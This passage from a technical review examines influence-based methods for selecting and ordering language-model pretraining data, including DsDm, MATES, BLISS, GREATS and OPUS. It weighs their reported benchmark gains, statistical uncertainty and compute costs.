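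The similarity methods again failed to beat random selection. At 1.3 billion parameters, the classifier averaged 35.6% and DSIR 35.2% when their target was Wikipedia, books and other well-written web text. Neither method beat random selection when the target was DsDm's three tasks. SemDeDup, which removes slices with nearly the same meaning as others, averaged 36.4%, about the same as random data.

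The benchmarks are also noisy. Doubling the compute on random data lowered accuracy on a bracket-matching task from 13.5% to 8.9%, although more training should not make a model worse at this task. The 2-point average gain may be imprecise, but the gains of 7 to 8 points each on CoQA, NewsQA and the Wikidata questions are harder to explain as noise.

The multiplier also leaves out the compute used for scoring. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, 1.2 billion passes take about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model took 2 × 10²⁰, so choosing its data used more than four times as much compute as training it. If the twofold multiplier held for larger models, a single training run would save as much compute as scoring used when the model had about 2.8 billion parameters. Engstrom and colleagues point out that most models in practical use are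 larger, and that a developer can save the projected gradients and reuse them in later runs.

### A second evaluation with smaller gains

*MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) used DsDm as a baseline for its own method. It also selected data from C4 and trained each model on 25 billion tokens, close to the 26 billion in the original 1.3-billion-parameter experiment. DsDm averaged 44.9% over nine benchmarks with a 410-million-parameter model, against 44.5% for random data, and 46.7% against 46.4% with a 1-billion-parameter model. Individual benchmarks have sampling errors of 0.5 to 2.1 points, so gains this small could easily be due to chance.

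The two evaluations share six benchmarks. The table shows how many points DsDm gained or lost on each one compared with random data.

| Benchmark | Engstrom and colleagues, 1.3B | Yu and colleagues, 410M | Yu and colleagues, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | +2.8 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | +3.1 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | −2.6 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
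| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | −2.2 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | +0.1 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | −1.1 | −0.5 | +1.2 |
| Average | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

Both studies found that DsDm has no average effect on these six benchmarks. In the original study, doubling the compute on random data raised the same average by 1.5 points, so Engstrom and colleagues would not have found the twofold multiplier if they had tested on these benchmarks alone. Most of the original gain came from CoQA, NewsQA, the Wikidata questions and TriviaQA, which are not among the second study's nine benchmarks.

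The studies' different reference sets may also help explain their different results. Yu and colleagues used only LAMBADA, dropping the two tasks most closely related to the original gains. Scores on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, rose when the reference set included SQuAD and fell when it did not. HellaSwag, which Engstrom and colleagues group with LAMBADA as a test of language understanding, showed the opposite pattern. This evidence is only suggestive, because several other things changed between the studies and most of the differences are small.

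Yu and colleagues also computed the scores differently, using an existing, well-trained model instead of four models trained on C4 for the purpose. Judging by their figures, scoring took about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a twentieth of the original compute. This still added 69% to the compute for training the 410-million-parameter model and 25% to that for the 1-billion-parameter one. The new scores may have been less accurate, so this was not a full test of the original method.

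Yu and colleagues blame DsDm's approximations and its use of an old checkpoint. In a short test, they gave a partly trained 410-million-parameter model 200 more training steps on data chosen in different ways. Data chosen with scores measured directly on the current model gave an average accuracy of 45.6%, compared with 44.8% for DsDm. This result supports their explanation, but that explanation cannot account for the gap between the two evaluations, because the original DsDm scores also came from fixed checkpoints. The choice of tasks explains more of that gap. Neither study shows that DsDm improves a model on all tasks, and no one has repeated the original experiment with the same reference set and all of its benchmarks.

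### Whether scores from small models hold for large ones

Scoring with small models saves a great deal of compute. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) estimates the compute needed to score 80 million sequences of 2,048 tokens with a single model. A 125-million-parameter model takes 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations, and an 8-billion-parameter model takes 2.8 × 10²², which is 3.5 times as much as training the larger model. Most of the operations in this estimate come from the random projection, but the DsDm paper found that this step took less than 1% of the running time. The true totals may therefore be lower, though the relative saving from a small model is large either way.

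A small model is useful for this only if training data affects it in roughly the same way as it affects the large model. Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of various sizes on ten datasets, including books, Wikipedia, scientific articles, and the text that DsDm had ranked best and worst. They compared the losses of small and large models on six test sets. The datasets generally ranked in much the same order for models with 57 million parameters as for models with 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute. This was true even for some tasks on which the small models did no better than guessing. For models that used 370 times less compute, the correlation with the large models' losses remained high on four test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test the kinds of ability that DsDm improved most.

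Telling these datasets apart is easier than choosing documents within a single web crawl. Books differ from computer documentation in obvious ways, and including DsDm's worst-ranked text widens the range of losses further, which tends to raise the correlation. A small model could rank the ten datasets correctly and still be unreliable at ranking two similar web pages.

Even the ranking of whole datasets can depend on how the small models are trained. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 ways of preparing pretraining data, using small models with 70 to 125 million parameters and larger ones with up to 1 billion. They tuned the larger models' training settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would. When the small models were trained at ordinary learning rates, their rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with those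 of the larger models. At learning rates ten to a hundred times lower, the correlation rose above 0.92.

Their explanation also applies to influence scores. After one small step of size η on some training data, the reference loss changes by approximately

−η g_ref · g_train + ½ η² g_trainᵀ H g_train

where g_ref and g_train are the gradients on the reference and training data, and H is the Hessian of the reference loss. The first term is the gradient similarity that TracIn uses, and it dominates when η is tiny. The second depends on curvature and matters more as η grows. In the one-parameter model, suppose θ is 5 and the reference point is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the point −5 lowers the reference loss to 2, while a step on the point 1 lowers it only to 3.38. With a learning rate of 0.5, the step on −5 overshoots and again gives a loss of 2, but the step on 1 now gives 0.5.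 Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that gradient similarity orders datasets in much the same way at different model sizes, while curvature effects can scramble the order. Their evidence concerns whole datasets, so it does not establish that scores for individual documents transfer as well.

The closest test for individual training examples used image classifiers. Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores with networks of different widths and, as Park and colleagues had done, compared summed scores with a large network's actual outputs. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the rank correlation was already weak, and it fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scoring network was a thousand times smaller. Scores can be equally weak in language-model pretraining. *STRIDE* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.09 to 0.15 for TracIn at four model sizes between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters.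 The correlations are low partly because of noise between training runs, which no score can predict.

Scores from small models may also miss connections that only larger models make, such as the thematic link Grosse and colleagues found between the shutdown query and a science-fiction novel. Sindlinger and colleagues expect the effect of scale to depend on what the model is learning. In their experiments, examples of reflexive pronouns such as "herself" drew on more closely related structures in larger models. They expect less change for sentences beginning "there is", which follow a simple surface pattern. A small model might therefore be a better guide to data for simple patterns than to data for abstract skills.

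Khaddaj and colleagues also tested selection. They computed DsDm scores with models of 125 to 760 million parameters and used each set of scores to choose data for a 760-million-parameter model, with LAMBADA and SQuAD as the targets. Every set of scores gave much better results than random selection, but the gain began to shrink once the compute used to train the scoring model fell to about a quarter of that used to train the target model. The original DsDm experiment was therefore less of an extrapolation than its parameter counts suggest. Its scoring models had a tenth as many parameters as the largest target model, but each trained on 84 billion tokens and used about a third as much compute.

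*BLISS* (2025), which tests another selection method, reports that a scoring model with 31 million parameters was good enough to choose pretraining data for a 410-million-parameter model, and that one with 160 million offered no clear advantage. The results of these pretraining experiments are encouraging, but none of the target models has more than 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

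Fine-tuning studies use larger models, and in them the match between the scoring model and the target can matter as much as their sizes. *SPICE* (2026) found that scoring models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters could choose a tenth of the data for targets in the same family with 70 billion or more, with results at least as good as training on all of it. But when the target was Qwen2-7B, data chosen by Llama 2 7B, a model of the same size from another family, gave worse results than data chosen by Qwen2-7B itself. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found a case where a different model did better than the target itself, with gradients from Llama 3.2 3B choosing better data than those from the older Llama 2 7B on three of five tasks. Some other small models chose poorly.

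Two studies from September 2026 found that influence scores from one model can be partly useful for another. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to filter fine-tuning data containing wrong advice, and compared removing the most influential fifth of examples with removing the least influential fifth. The difference was generally greatest when the scores came from the target model. Scores from other models still helped, but those from larger models were not consistently better. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used rankings from a 1-billion-parameter model to choose which examples to rewrite before training three other models. Rewriting sometimes had a stronger effect with these rankings than with each model's own, and sometimes a weaker one.

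## Predicting influence with a small model as training proceeds

DsDm scores every document once, using models that stay fixed while the model in training changes. Computing fresh gradients for the whole pool at each stage would keep the scores up to date, but it would take a great deal of compute. When Yu and colleagues computed gradient similarity for a whole pool once, choosing the data for a 410-million-parameter model took about 38 times as much compute as training it. Their method, MATES, measures influence directly on a small sample of documents. It then trains a small network, called a data influence model, to predict a document's influence score from its text, and uses it to score the rest of the pool.

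### How MATES works

1. Train the main model on random data for 10,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens.
2. Pause. Train the current model on one held-out document for a single step, measure how far the loss falls on 1,024 examples from LAMBADA, and restore the model.
3. Repeat this probe for 80,000 documents at the first pause and 20,000 at each later one.
4. Fine-tune BERT-base, an older language model with about 110 million parameters, to predict the measured scores from the text.
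5. Score the candidate pool with BERT and draw a fifth of it by Gumbel-top-k selection, which makes better-scored documents more likely to enter the training set.
6. Train the main model on these documents for 10,000 steps, then return to step 2.

At each pause, BERT continues from its previous version. This needs less than half as many probes as starting again from the original BERT.

The predictions lose some accuracy, but perhaps not much. In the 200-step comparison with DsDm, data chosen by predicted scores led to an average accuracy of 45.4%, against 45.6% for measured scores. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) attributes the remaining inaccuracy to the small predictor's limited capacity. Yu and colleagues did find that larger predictors matched the probes better, but the improvement levelled off at BERT-large.

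### What a one-step probe measures

Yu and colleagues derive the probe from the influence function. Adding another copy of a document z moves the minimum by Δ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*). The score is therefore roughly a difference between two losses on the reference set:

S(z, ref) / n ≈ L(ref, θ*) − L(ref, θ* + Δ)

Calculating Δ would require the inverse Hessian. Yu and colleagues instead start from the current parameters θ and take one ordinary training step on z, which gives new parameters θ′:

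probe score = L(ref, θ) − L(ref, θ′)

The derivation assumes that θ′ approximates θ* + Δ, but the two can differ considerably. A plain gradient step is −η ∇L(z, θ), with no inverse Hessian, and a model in the middle of training is not at a minimum. Yu and colleagues appeal to damping here, but damping only makes the Hessian invertible and does not make the gradient of the training loss zero.

For a small step, the probe score is approximately η ∇L(ref, θ) · ∇L(z, θ), which is TracIn's formula for a single step. The probe is therefore easier to justify as a direct measurement of one training step than as an estimate of the influence function. It is more accurate than TracIn's dot product because it includes the curvature of the reference loss. However, it gives full credit to both copies of a duplicated document, as TracIn does, and it cannot show how much of the effect will remain after later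 training.

MATES also assumes that the effects of separate documents add up. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained on batches of 16 documents and used regression to separate the documents' effects. The resulting scores ranked documents much as single-document probes did. But the test batches were much smaller than real ones, which contain 512 documents, and each stage of training uses about 5 million documents. *OPUS* (2026) explains that a follow-up method, Group-MATES, drops the assumption to avoid choosing redundant documents.

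### Results and their uncertainty

Yu and colleagues trained models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of C4. Selecting data with MATES instead of at random raised average accuracy over nine benchmarks from 44.5% to 45.8% for the smaller model and from 46.4% to 47.5% for the larger one. The smaller model improved on eight benchmarks and the larger one on all nine.

The paper prints an error of 1.4 points beside both MATES averages. This matches the root mean square of the nine benchmark errors, so it describes a typical single benchmark. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel in the average, whose own error is

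√(1.5² + 1.0² + 1.3² + 1.7² + 2.1² + 0.9² + 0.5² + 1.1² + 1.4²) / 9 ≈ 0.45

The difference between two such averages has an error of about 0.64, so the gains, 1.3 and 1.0 points before rounding, are about 2.1 and 1.6 times their errors. The true errors are probably somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions.

These errors reflect only the limited number of test questions. Training with a different random seed could also change the result, and Yu and colleagues report no repeated runs. The later *BLISS* paper hints at how large this variation might be. In its largest experiment, the average scores of the two models being compared already differed by 0.7 points when both had trained only on random data. The gains from MATES are therefore probably real, but their size is uncertain.

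Yu and colleagues also report that the 1-billion-parameter model reached the random-data model's final accuracy with 43% of the total compute. With random data, going from the smaller model to the larger one took 2.8 times as much compute and raised average accuracy by only 1.9 points, so an error of half a point could change the estimated saving a great deal. A simpler method, SemDeDup, also achieved much of the gain, reaching 45.2% and 47.1%.

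### What the selection costs

The table shows the compute for each part of MATES, in units of 10¹⁹ operations.

| Part of the process | 410M model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the main model | 6.35 | 17.67 |
| Probing documents | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Fitting BERT to the probes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Scoring the pool with BERT | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Total | 8.11 | 19.97 |

Selection adds 28% to the compute for training the smaller model and 13% for the larger one. The share falls because scoring the pool takes the same amount of compute whatever the size of the main model. These figures exclude the compute used to pretrain BERT.

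Selection takes a larger share of the time than of the compute, because the probes handle one document at a time. The BLISS paper reports that selection took 18 hours for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. Yu and colleagues report training times of two and four days on the same type and number of graphics processors, so selection takes about a third as long as training. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes an alternative, notes that every probe also requires a pass over the whole reference set, so a larger set makes every probe slower.

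### The choice of reference set

Yu and colleagues compared reference sets by training the 410-million-parameter model for 200 more steps on data chosen by measured scores. They tried LAMBADA, school science questions from ARC-Easy in two formats, and FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions.

| Reference set | ARC-Easy | BoolQ | HellaSwag | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
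| LAMBADA | 42.2 | 59.1 | 41.9 | 45.9 |
| ARC-Easy, multiple choice | 42.4 | 58.0 | 41.1 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy, answer written out | 43.0 | 58.5 | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| FLAN | 45.1 | 56.2 | 40.5 | 46.0 |

The averages are too close to rank, but the choice seems to raise accuracy on some tasks and lower it on others. With FLAN, the model did 2.9 points better on ARC-Easy than with LAMBADA and 2.9 points worse on BoolQ. A 200-step test cannot show how large these differences would become over a full run.

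Yu and colleagues also justify choosing LAMBADA by its correlation with the nine-benchmark average. Across checkpoints, the rank correlation was 0.88, higher than for ARC-Easy or PIQA, which are among the nine. This is a reasonable way to choose a reference set, but it relies on the same benchmarks later used for testing. LAMBADA might look less suitable if the final tests covered programming or mathematics.

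### How much a model's data preferences shift

MATES is worth its repeated pauses only if the most useful documents change during training. In the earlier one-parameter example, training on the point 1 helped at θ = 5 but did harm at θ = 1.5. With the same learning rate (0.1) and reference point (2), the probe scores of all three training points are:

| Training point | Score when θ = 5 | Score when θ = 1.5 |
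|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.12 | −0.026 |
| 2 | +0.855 | +0.024 |
| 6 | −0.305 | +0.124 |

The ranking reverses, so a developer who kept the scores from the first checkpoint would choose the worst point at the second.

In real language models the shift is less extreme. Yu and colleagues fitted data influence models to probes from a single checkpoint, taken 10,000 or 50,000 steps into training on random data, and then froze them. The rank correlation between the frozen predictors' estimates and fresh probes stayed below 0.5 throughout training, while for regularly updated predictors it rose to about 0.7 by step 40,000. Selecting data with the frozen predictors also gave clearly lower benchmark accuracy, especially early on. But the frozen predictors learned from a model trained on random data, while the updated ones learned from the model they were selecting for, so timing may not explain the whole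 difference.

The paper also tracks how the rankings of individual documents change during training. The highest-scoring text at 10,000 steps was a biblical story. A Wikipedia passage about American football ranked near the top at 20,000 steps, a page about critical thinking in universities at 30,000, and a page about forklift training at 40,000. By 20,000 steps, the story had fallen to rank 6,376 among 80,000 sampled documents, and by 30,000 the football passage had fallen to rank 22,998.

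These examples are weaker evidence than they appear. A document at the top of a noisy ranking will usually fall when remeasured, even if nothing has changed. The story also still ranked in the top 8% after its fall. Of the four documents, only the football passage left the top fifth between the checkpoints shown.

More frequent updates didn't help either. In the last 10,000 steps, updating BERT every 2,500 or 5,000 steps gave averages of 45.6% and 45.7%, against 45.8% with a single update. The influence of training data on this model therefore seems to change slowly enough that a few updates per run are sufficient. The best schedule may depend on model size. In the Pythia runs that Nishida and colleagues studied, several shifts in influence came later in smaller models, and the shifts were generally weaker in larger ones. Influence in a small proxy model could therefore shift at different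 times than in its target model.

### Changing only the order of the data

If documents are more useful at some points in training than at others, a developer might get a better model by reordering them without discarding any. Researchers call a planned order a curriculum, and most curricula go from easy to hard. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) set the order with influence scores instead. They used data from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter.

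The method first trains a model on documents totaling 10 million words, in random order, and saves a checkpoint after each of ten passes. At each checkpoint, a document's score is the similarity between its gradient and the average gradient of all the training documents, so typical documents score higher than outliers. A new model then trains on the documents sorted by score, with a new order for each pass. The procedure requires two training runs, plus computing the gradients.

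Schoenegger and colleagues trained 84 models, using two architectures, three datasets and 14 orderings. One ordering went from low-influence to high-influence documents and gave extra weight to those that stayed influential over several passes. It beat random order in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.0 points for Llama models with 97 million parameters and by 4.0 to 8.7 points for RoBERTa models with 126 million.

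Other influence curricula hurt performance. Two of them moved gradually from one end of the influence ranking to the other over the whole run, instead of covering all the data in each pass. These two produced the worst results for Llama, 3.1 to 5.0 points below random order. Another curriculum dropped the least influential half of the documents in each pass. On the standard BabyLM dataset, child-directed speech then made up over 90% of the training examples, compared with about half of the original documents.

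It is also unclear why the successful curricula worked. Sorting from high to low influence did about as well as sorting from low to high, so the direction may not matter. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that sorting may help by putting similar documents in the same batch. On the standard dataset, a hand-made order from child-directed speech to books improved RoBERTa by 11.8 points, almost as much as the 12.4 points from the best influence curriculum.

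Another reason for doubt is that each condition had only one run. Also, on two of the three datasets, the Llama model trained in random order ended with a higher evaluation loss than it started with, so some curricula may have looked good because this baseline had failed.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) concludes from the BabyLM competition that ordering data by hand does not consistently help, while orders based on the model have substantial effects. These effects may shrink in larger models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three linguistic curricula in Pythia models. The curricula reduced signs of unstable training in the smaller models, but the difference was smaller in larger models. None of these curricula ordered data by influence, and no one has shown that influence curricula help at the scale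 of current language models.

### BLISS: learning the scores through a proxy

BLISS, first released in October 2025 and published at ICML 2026, trains the predictor differently to address two weaknesses of MATES. A probe measures influence only one step ahead, and BERT has already learned from a large body of text, so some of the gain could come from that prior knowledge. BLISS instead trains all its models from scratch.

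It uses two small networks. The proxy model stands in for the large model, and the score model reads a document z_i and gives it a score h_i. The scores become weights that add up to one:

P_i = exp(h_i) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

The method then solves a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation nested inside another. The inner problem trains the proxy on the weighted documents:

minimise over θ_p: Σ P_i L(z_i, θ_p) + γ D + λ‖θ_p‖²

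D measures how much the proxy's predictions differ from the large model's, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The outer problem adjusts the score model so that the proxy trained this way has a low loss on LAMBADA.

The influence function reappears in the outer problem. Raising h_i changes the reference loss at the rate

−P_i (S_i − S̄)

where S_i is the document's influence score on the proxy and S̄ is the weighted average score. Training therefore raises the score of a document whose influence is above average and lowers the others. The inverse Hessian belongs to the small proxy, which makes it cheaper to handle, and BLISS approximates its effect with three steps of an iterative solver. At the published step size of 0.01, a solver that starts from zero would barely correct for curvature except where it is very strong. The score may therefore be close to plain gradient similarity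 on the proxy.

BLISS runs in five rounds of 10,000 training steps, the first on random data. In each later round, it updates the score model 3,000 times on a small sample, scores a new fifth of the corpus, and keeps the highest-scoring 20%. It carries the score model over between rounds but resets the proxy to its early state so that the proxy can adapt to the new data.

| Average accuracy, % | Random data | MATES | BLISS |
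|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410M | 44.5 | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| Pythia, 1B | 46.4 | 47.5 | 47.9 |

The BLISS paper tested the published 410-million-parameter MATES model again, which explains the small change from 45.8. BLISS's advantage over MATES is smaller than the test error at both model sizes. The differences on individual benchmarks were larger. At 1 billion parameters, BLISS was 2.5 points ahead of MATES on HellaSwag, five times that benchmark's error. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, it was 2.9 points behind MATES and also did worse than random data. The paper reports that BLISS reached MATES's accuracy 1.7 times as fast in this setting.

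The BLISS paper also trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on the data chosen for the 1-billion-parameter ones. After 15 billion tokens, BLISS averaged 49.0% and MATES 47.6%. BLISS had been 0.7 points behind after the first round, when data was chosen at random, so it gained 2.1 points more than MATES during selection. On a 500-million-parameter LLaMA model, both methods started at 43.1%, and BLISS finished at 45.7% and MATES at 45.0%.

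The evidence for the nested design is mixed. After 10 billion tokens, the 410-million-parameter model averaged 44.7% with the full method and 44.2% with a simpler version that updated both small networks together. But the full method was 3.7 points worse on HellaSwag, and most of its advantage came from BoolQ and LogiQA. In a separate test, mixing four reference sets gave 44.1%, which was lower than using LAMBADA alone.

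BLISS uses almost as much compute as MATES, 8.08 × 10¹⁹ operations against 8.11 × 10¹⁹ for the smaller model. The paper lists the same compute for scoring at both model sizes, although the score model is five times larger in one case, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. BLISS more clearly saves time. It took 5 hours to select data for the smaller model, compared with 18 for MATES, and 12 hours instead of 30 for the larger one, but it used more memory.

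### Successors in 2026

MATES's results were notable in 2024, but its models are small by current standards, and researchers now use it mainly as a baseline for newer methods. Its 2026 successors reduce the compute needed to keep scores up to date more than MATES did.

BLADE reverses the MATES probe, which trains on each document and tests on the reference set. It periodically copies the current model, trains the copy for a few steps on both reference and training data, and compares the two models' losses on candidate text. It keeps the tokens whose loss falls most in the copy. If the copy takes one small step on the reference data alone, the fall in loss on z is about η ∇L(ref, θ) · ∇L(z, θ), the same approximation as for a MATES probe. In the one-parameter model at θ = 5, the reversed probe gives the point 1 a score of 1.155, compared with 1.12 from the original. One updated copy can score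 any number of candidates, with no Hessian and no separate predictor. BLADE reports better results than earlier selection methods.

*DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) uses a much simpler predictor. Before training, an existing language model turns each document into an embedding of 768 numbers. A linear formula then predicts influence from the embedding. DAiSy fits this formula to documents the main model is already training on, computing each document's gradient similarity to the reference set during the ordinary gradient calculation. It collects these scores every four steps and refits the formula every ten. Because it reuses training gradients and computes the embeddings only once, it needs neither separate probes nor repeated passes over the pool with BERT.

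Fan and Jaggi put the extra compute at about 5.6% of training. This covers the similarity calculations and updates to the reference gradient, but not the embeddings. A developer can reuse the embeddings in later runs, but must first compute them for the whole pool with a network of roughly BERT's size. DAiSy also learns mostly from documents it has already selected, whereas MATES probes a random sample. DAiSy may therefore be slow to adapt when a kind of text it has been rejecting becomes useful.

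Fan and Jaggi report that, on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, DAiSy gave better results than random selection and MATES for models with 124 and 720 million parameters. In the main comparison, the reference set came from the training questions of five of the test benchmarks, so the gains partly reflect targeted selection. A fixed rule that chose documents with embeddings similar to the reference set did about as well as DAiSy when selecting one candidate in two or four. DAiSy did better only when it could choose from at least 16 times as much text as it needed.

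## Choosing the data for each training step

MATES updates its scores every 10,000 steps. Other methods choose new data at every step. They read a buffer of candidates, score each one with the current model, train on the best and discard the rest. The scores are never out of date, and the developer needs no separate scoring model. But scoring inside the training loop adds computation that slows down the whole run. These methods also compare each candidate only with the others in its buffer, so they can discard a fairly good candidate from a strong buffer and keep a worse one from a weak buffer.

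### Scoring a candidate by the next step

Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *GREATS* (2024), derive their score from the quantity that a MATES probe measures, the fall in reference loss after one training step, but they consider a whole set of candidates instead of a single document. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 candidates from 32, so GREATS adds one at a time and estimates how much each remaining one would contribute. Under plain gradient descent, if the batch already contains a set B, adding a candidate z lowers the reference loss by about

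η g_z · g_ref(B)

where g_z is the gradient on z and g_ref(B) is the reference gradient after a step on B. Recomputing this gradient after every choice would take another pass over the reference examples, so GREATS estimates it from the current reference gradient g_ref and the Hessian H of the reference loss:

g_ref(B) ≈ g_ref − η H Σ g_b, summing over the members b of B

Substituting this into the previous expression gives the score:

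score(z) = η g_z · g_ref − η² g_zᵀ H Σ g_b

The first term is the gradient similarity that TracIn uses. The second is a redundancy penalty, which lowers the score of a candidate whose gradient resembles those of examples already chosen for the batch. To save computation, GREATS can replace H with the identity matrix, which turns the penalty into dot products between gradients. This shortcut weights overlap equally in every direction, although overlap matters more in directions where the loss curves sharply.

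In the one-parameter example with θ = 5, a reference point of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the point 1 has a gradient of 4 and the reference gradient is 3, so the point first scores 1.2. Once it is in the batch, a second copy scores 1.2 − 0.16 = 1.04. The loss actually falls by 1.12 with the first copy and by a further 0.96 with the second, so the penalty of 0.16 equals the difference between the two falls. A MATES probe would give each copy 1.12.

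The GREATS paper also tests the approximation on a GPT-2 model after 3,500 training steps, comparing predicted and actual falls in loss for different subsets of a batch. Adding the second term improved the correlation between the two. This supports the formula with the true Hessian, but not necessarily the identity shortcut. Like the MATES probe, the score estimates the effect of only one training step.

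### Comparing gradients without storing them

The score requires a separate gradient for each candidate, whereas ordinary training needs only their sum. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, keeping 32 separate gradients would mean storing 48 billion numbers. GREATS avoids this with a technique called the ghost inner-product.

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector a by a matrix of weights. The backward pass produces another vector, b, which holds the slope of the loss for each of the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weights is a table of every entry of a multiplied by every entry of b. The dot product of two such tables simplifies to

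(a₁ · a₂)(b₁ · b₂)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this takes one dot product of length 1,000 and one of length 4,000, instead of one of length 4 million. A text contributes one table per token, so comparing two texts means adding up this product over every pair of tokens, one from each text. Ordinary training already computes the vectors a and b, so a single forward and backward pass over the candidates and reference examples provides everything the score needs. The GREATS paper reports a running time close to that of regular training.

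### Why the optimiser matters

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers rarely train language models that way. They usually use AdamW, an optimiser, which is a rule that reshapes the gradient before changing the parameters. AdamW keeps a running average v_j of the squared gradient of each parameter j, and divides that parameter's step by √v_j. This makes steps larger, relative to the gradient, for parameters whose gradients are usually small.

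AdamW's scaling can reverse the ranking of two documents. Suppose a model has two parameters, with typical gradients of 10 and 0.1, and the reference gradient is 1 for both. Document A has the gradient (5, 0) and document B has (0, 0.5). Plain gradient similarity assumes an unscaled update, which AdamW would not make, and gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 0.5. After AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size, A scores 0.5 and B scores 5.

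The optimiser-aware score for AdamW is

η Σ_j g_z,j g_ref,j / (√v_j + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also carries over part of its previous updates, but this part is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking.

The formula uses the previous step's v_j, although the new batch also changes v_j slightly. In their paper on the fine-tuning method *Filter-then-Weight*, Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026) point out that without this simplification, the effects of separate examples could not simply be added together, because each example would change the scaling of the others. They also save computation by scaling the reference gradient once instead of scaling every candidate's gradient, which gives the same dot products.

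Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the strength of the update across the matrix's principal directions, so that a few strong directions don't dominate. This mixes the entries of the gradient, so scaling each entry separately can't reproduce it, and a scoring method has to approximate the whole transformation.

### How OPUS works

*OPUS*, released in February 2026 and published at ICML 2026, applies optimiser-aware scoring to pretraining with both AdamW and Muon. The method works as follows:

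1. Before training, turn benchmark examples and pretraining documents into embeddings. Put the documents most similar to any benchmark example into the reference set, up to 30 million tokens.
2. At each training step, read a buffer of candidate sequences and a batch of eight reference examples.
3. Run the model forward and backward on the reference examples and on 512 tokens from each candidate.
4. Apply the optimiser's transformation to each candidate's gradient, using the optimiser's state at the start of the step.
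5. Compress the results and compute the scores, with a redundancy penalty as in GREATS.
6. Draw half of the buffer at random, favouring sequences with high scores and updating the penalties after each draw.
7. Train on the chosen sequences at full length.

OPUS does the compression in step 5 with CountSketch, which, like TRAK's random projection, roughly preserves dot products. CountSketch assigns each entry of a gradient to one of 8,192 slots at random, gives it a random sign, and adds up the entries in each slot. In GPT-2 XL, this makes the gradient of the largest weight matrix 1,250 times shorter.

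Step 6 draws each remaining candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the temperature. This is Gumbel-top-k selection, except that the scores change after each draw. The draw is random because eight reference examples give a noisy gradient, and if the highest-scoring candidates were always chosen, the selection would partly reflect that noise.

The 512-token limit saves much of the computation but may make the scores less reliable. *OPUS* trains GPT-2 Large on sequences of 24,576 tokens and GPT-2 XL on sequences of 6,144, so each score depends on only about 2% or 8% of the sequence being scored. Web pages are usually much shorter than these sequences, so the scored tokens may come from a different page than most of the sequence.

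*OPUS* reports that selecting data at every step would make training more than 3.5 times slower if implemented directly, and that its shortcuts reduce the overhead to 4.7% for GPT-2 XL. The 4.7% figure looks low because, with half of the candidates discarded, the model scores 1,024 tokens for every 6,144 it trains on, or 17% as many, and each scored token needs both a forward and a backward pass.

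### Results on FineWeb

The main experiment trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) from scratch on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public web corpus. The table shows average accuracy over ten benchmarks. A quality classifier was the best of the seven rival methods in each setting.

| Model and optimiser | Random data | Best rival | OPUS | Random data, 60 billion tokens |
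|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Muon | 39.72 | 40.20 | 40.25 | 40.13 |
| Large, AdamW | 39.29 | 40.38 | 41.43 | 39.60 |
| XL, Muon | 40.29 | 40.74 | 41.75 | 41.29 |
| XL, AdamW | 40.36 | 40.43 | 41.01 | 41.29 |

OPUS had the highest average score at 30 billion tokens in all four settings, but its lead for Large with Muon was only 0.05 points. Its clearest success was Large with AdamW, where it beat random data on nine of the ten benchmarks and outperformed training on twice as much random data.

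The result for XL with Muon is weaker than it looks because about four-fifths of OPUS's gain over random data came from the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The scores correspond to 50 right answers out of 104 for OPUS and 38 for random data, both below the roughly 52 expected from guessing between two options. Without WSC, OPUS averages 41.05, random data 40.71, and QuRating, one of the quality classifiers, 41.18.

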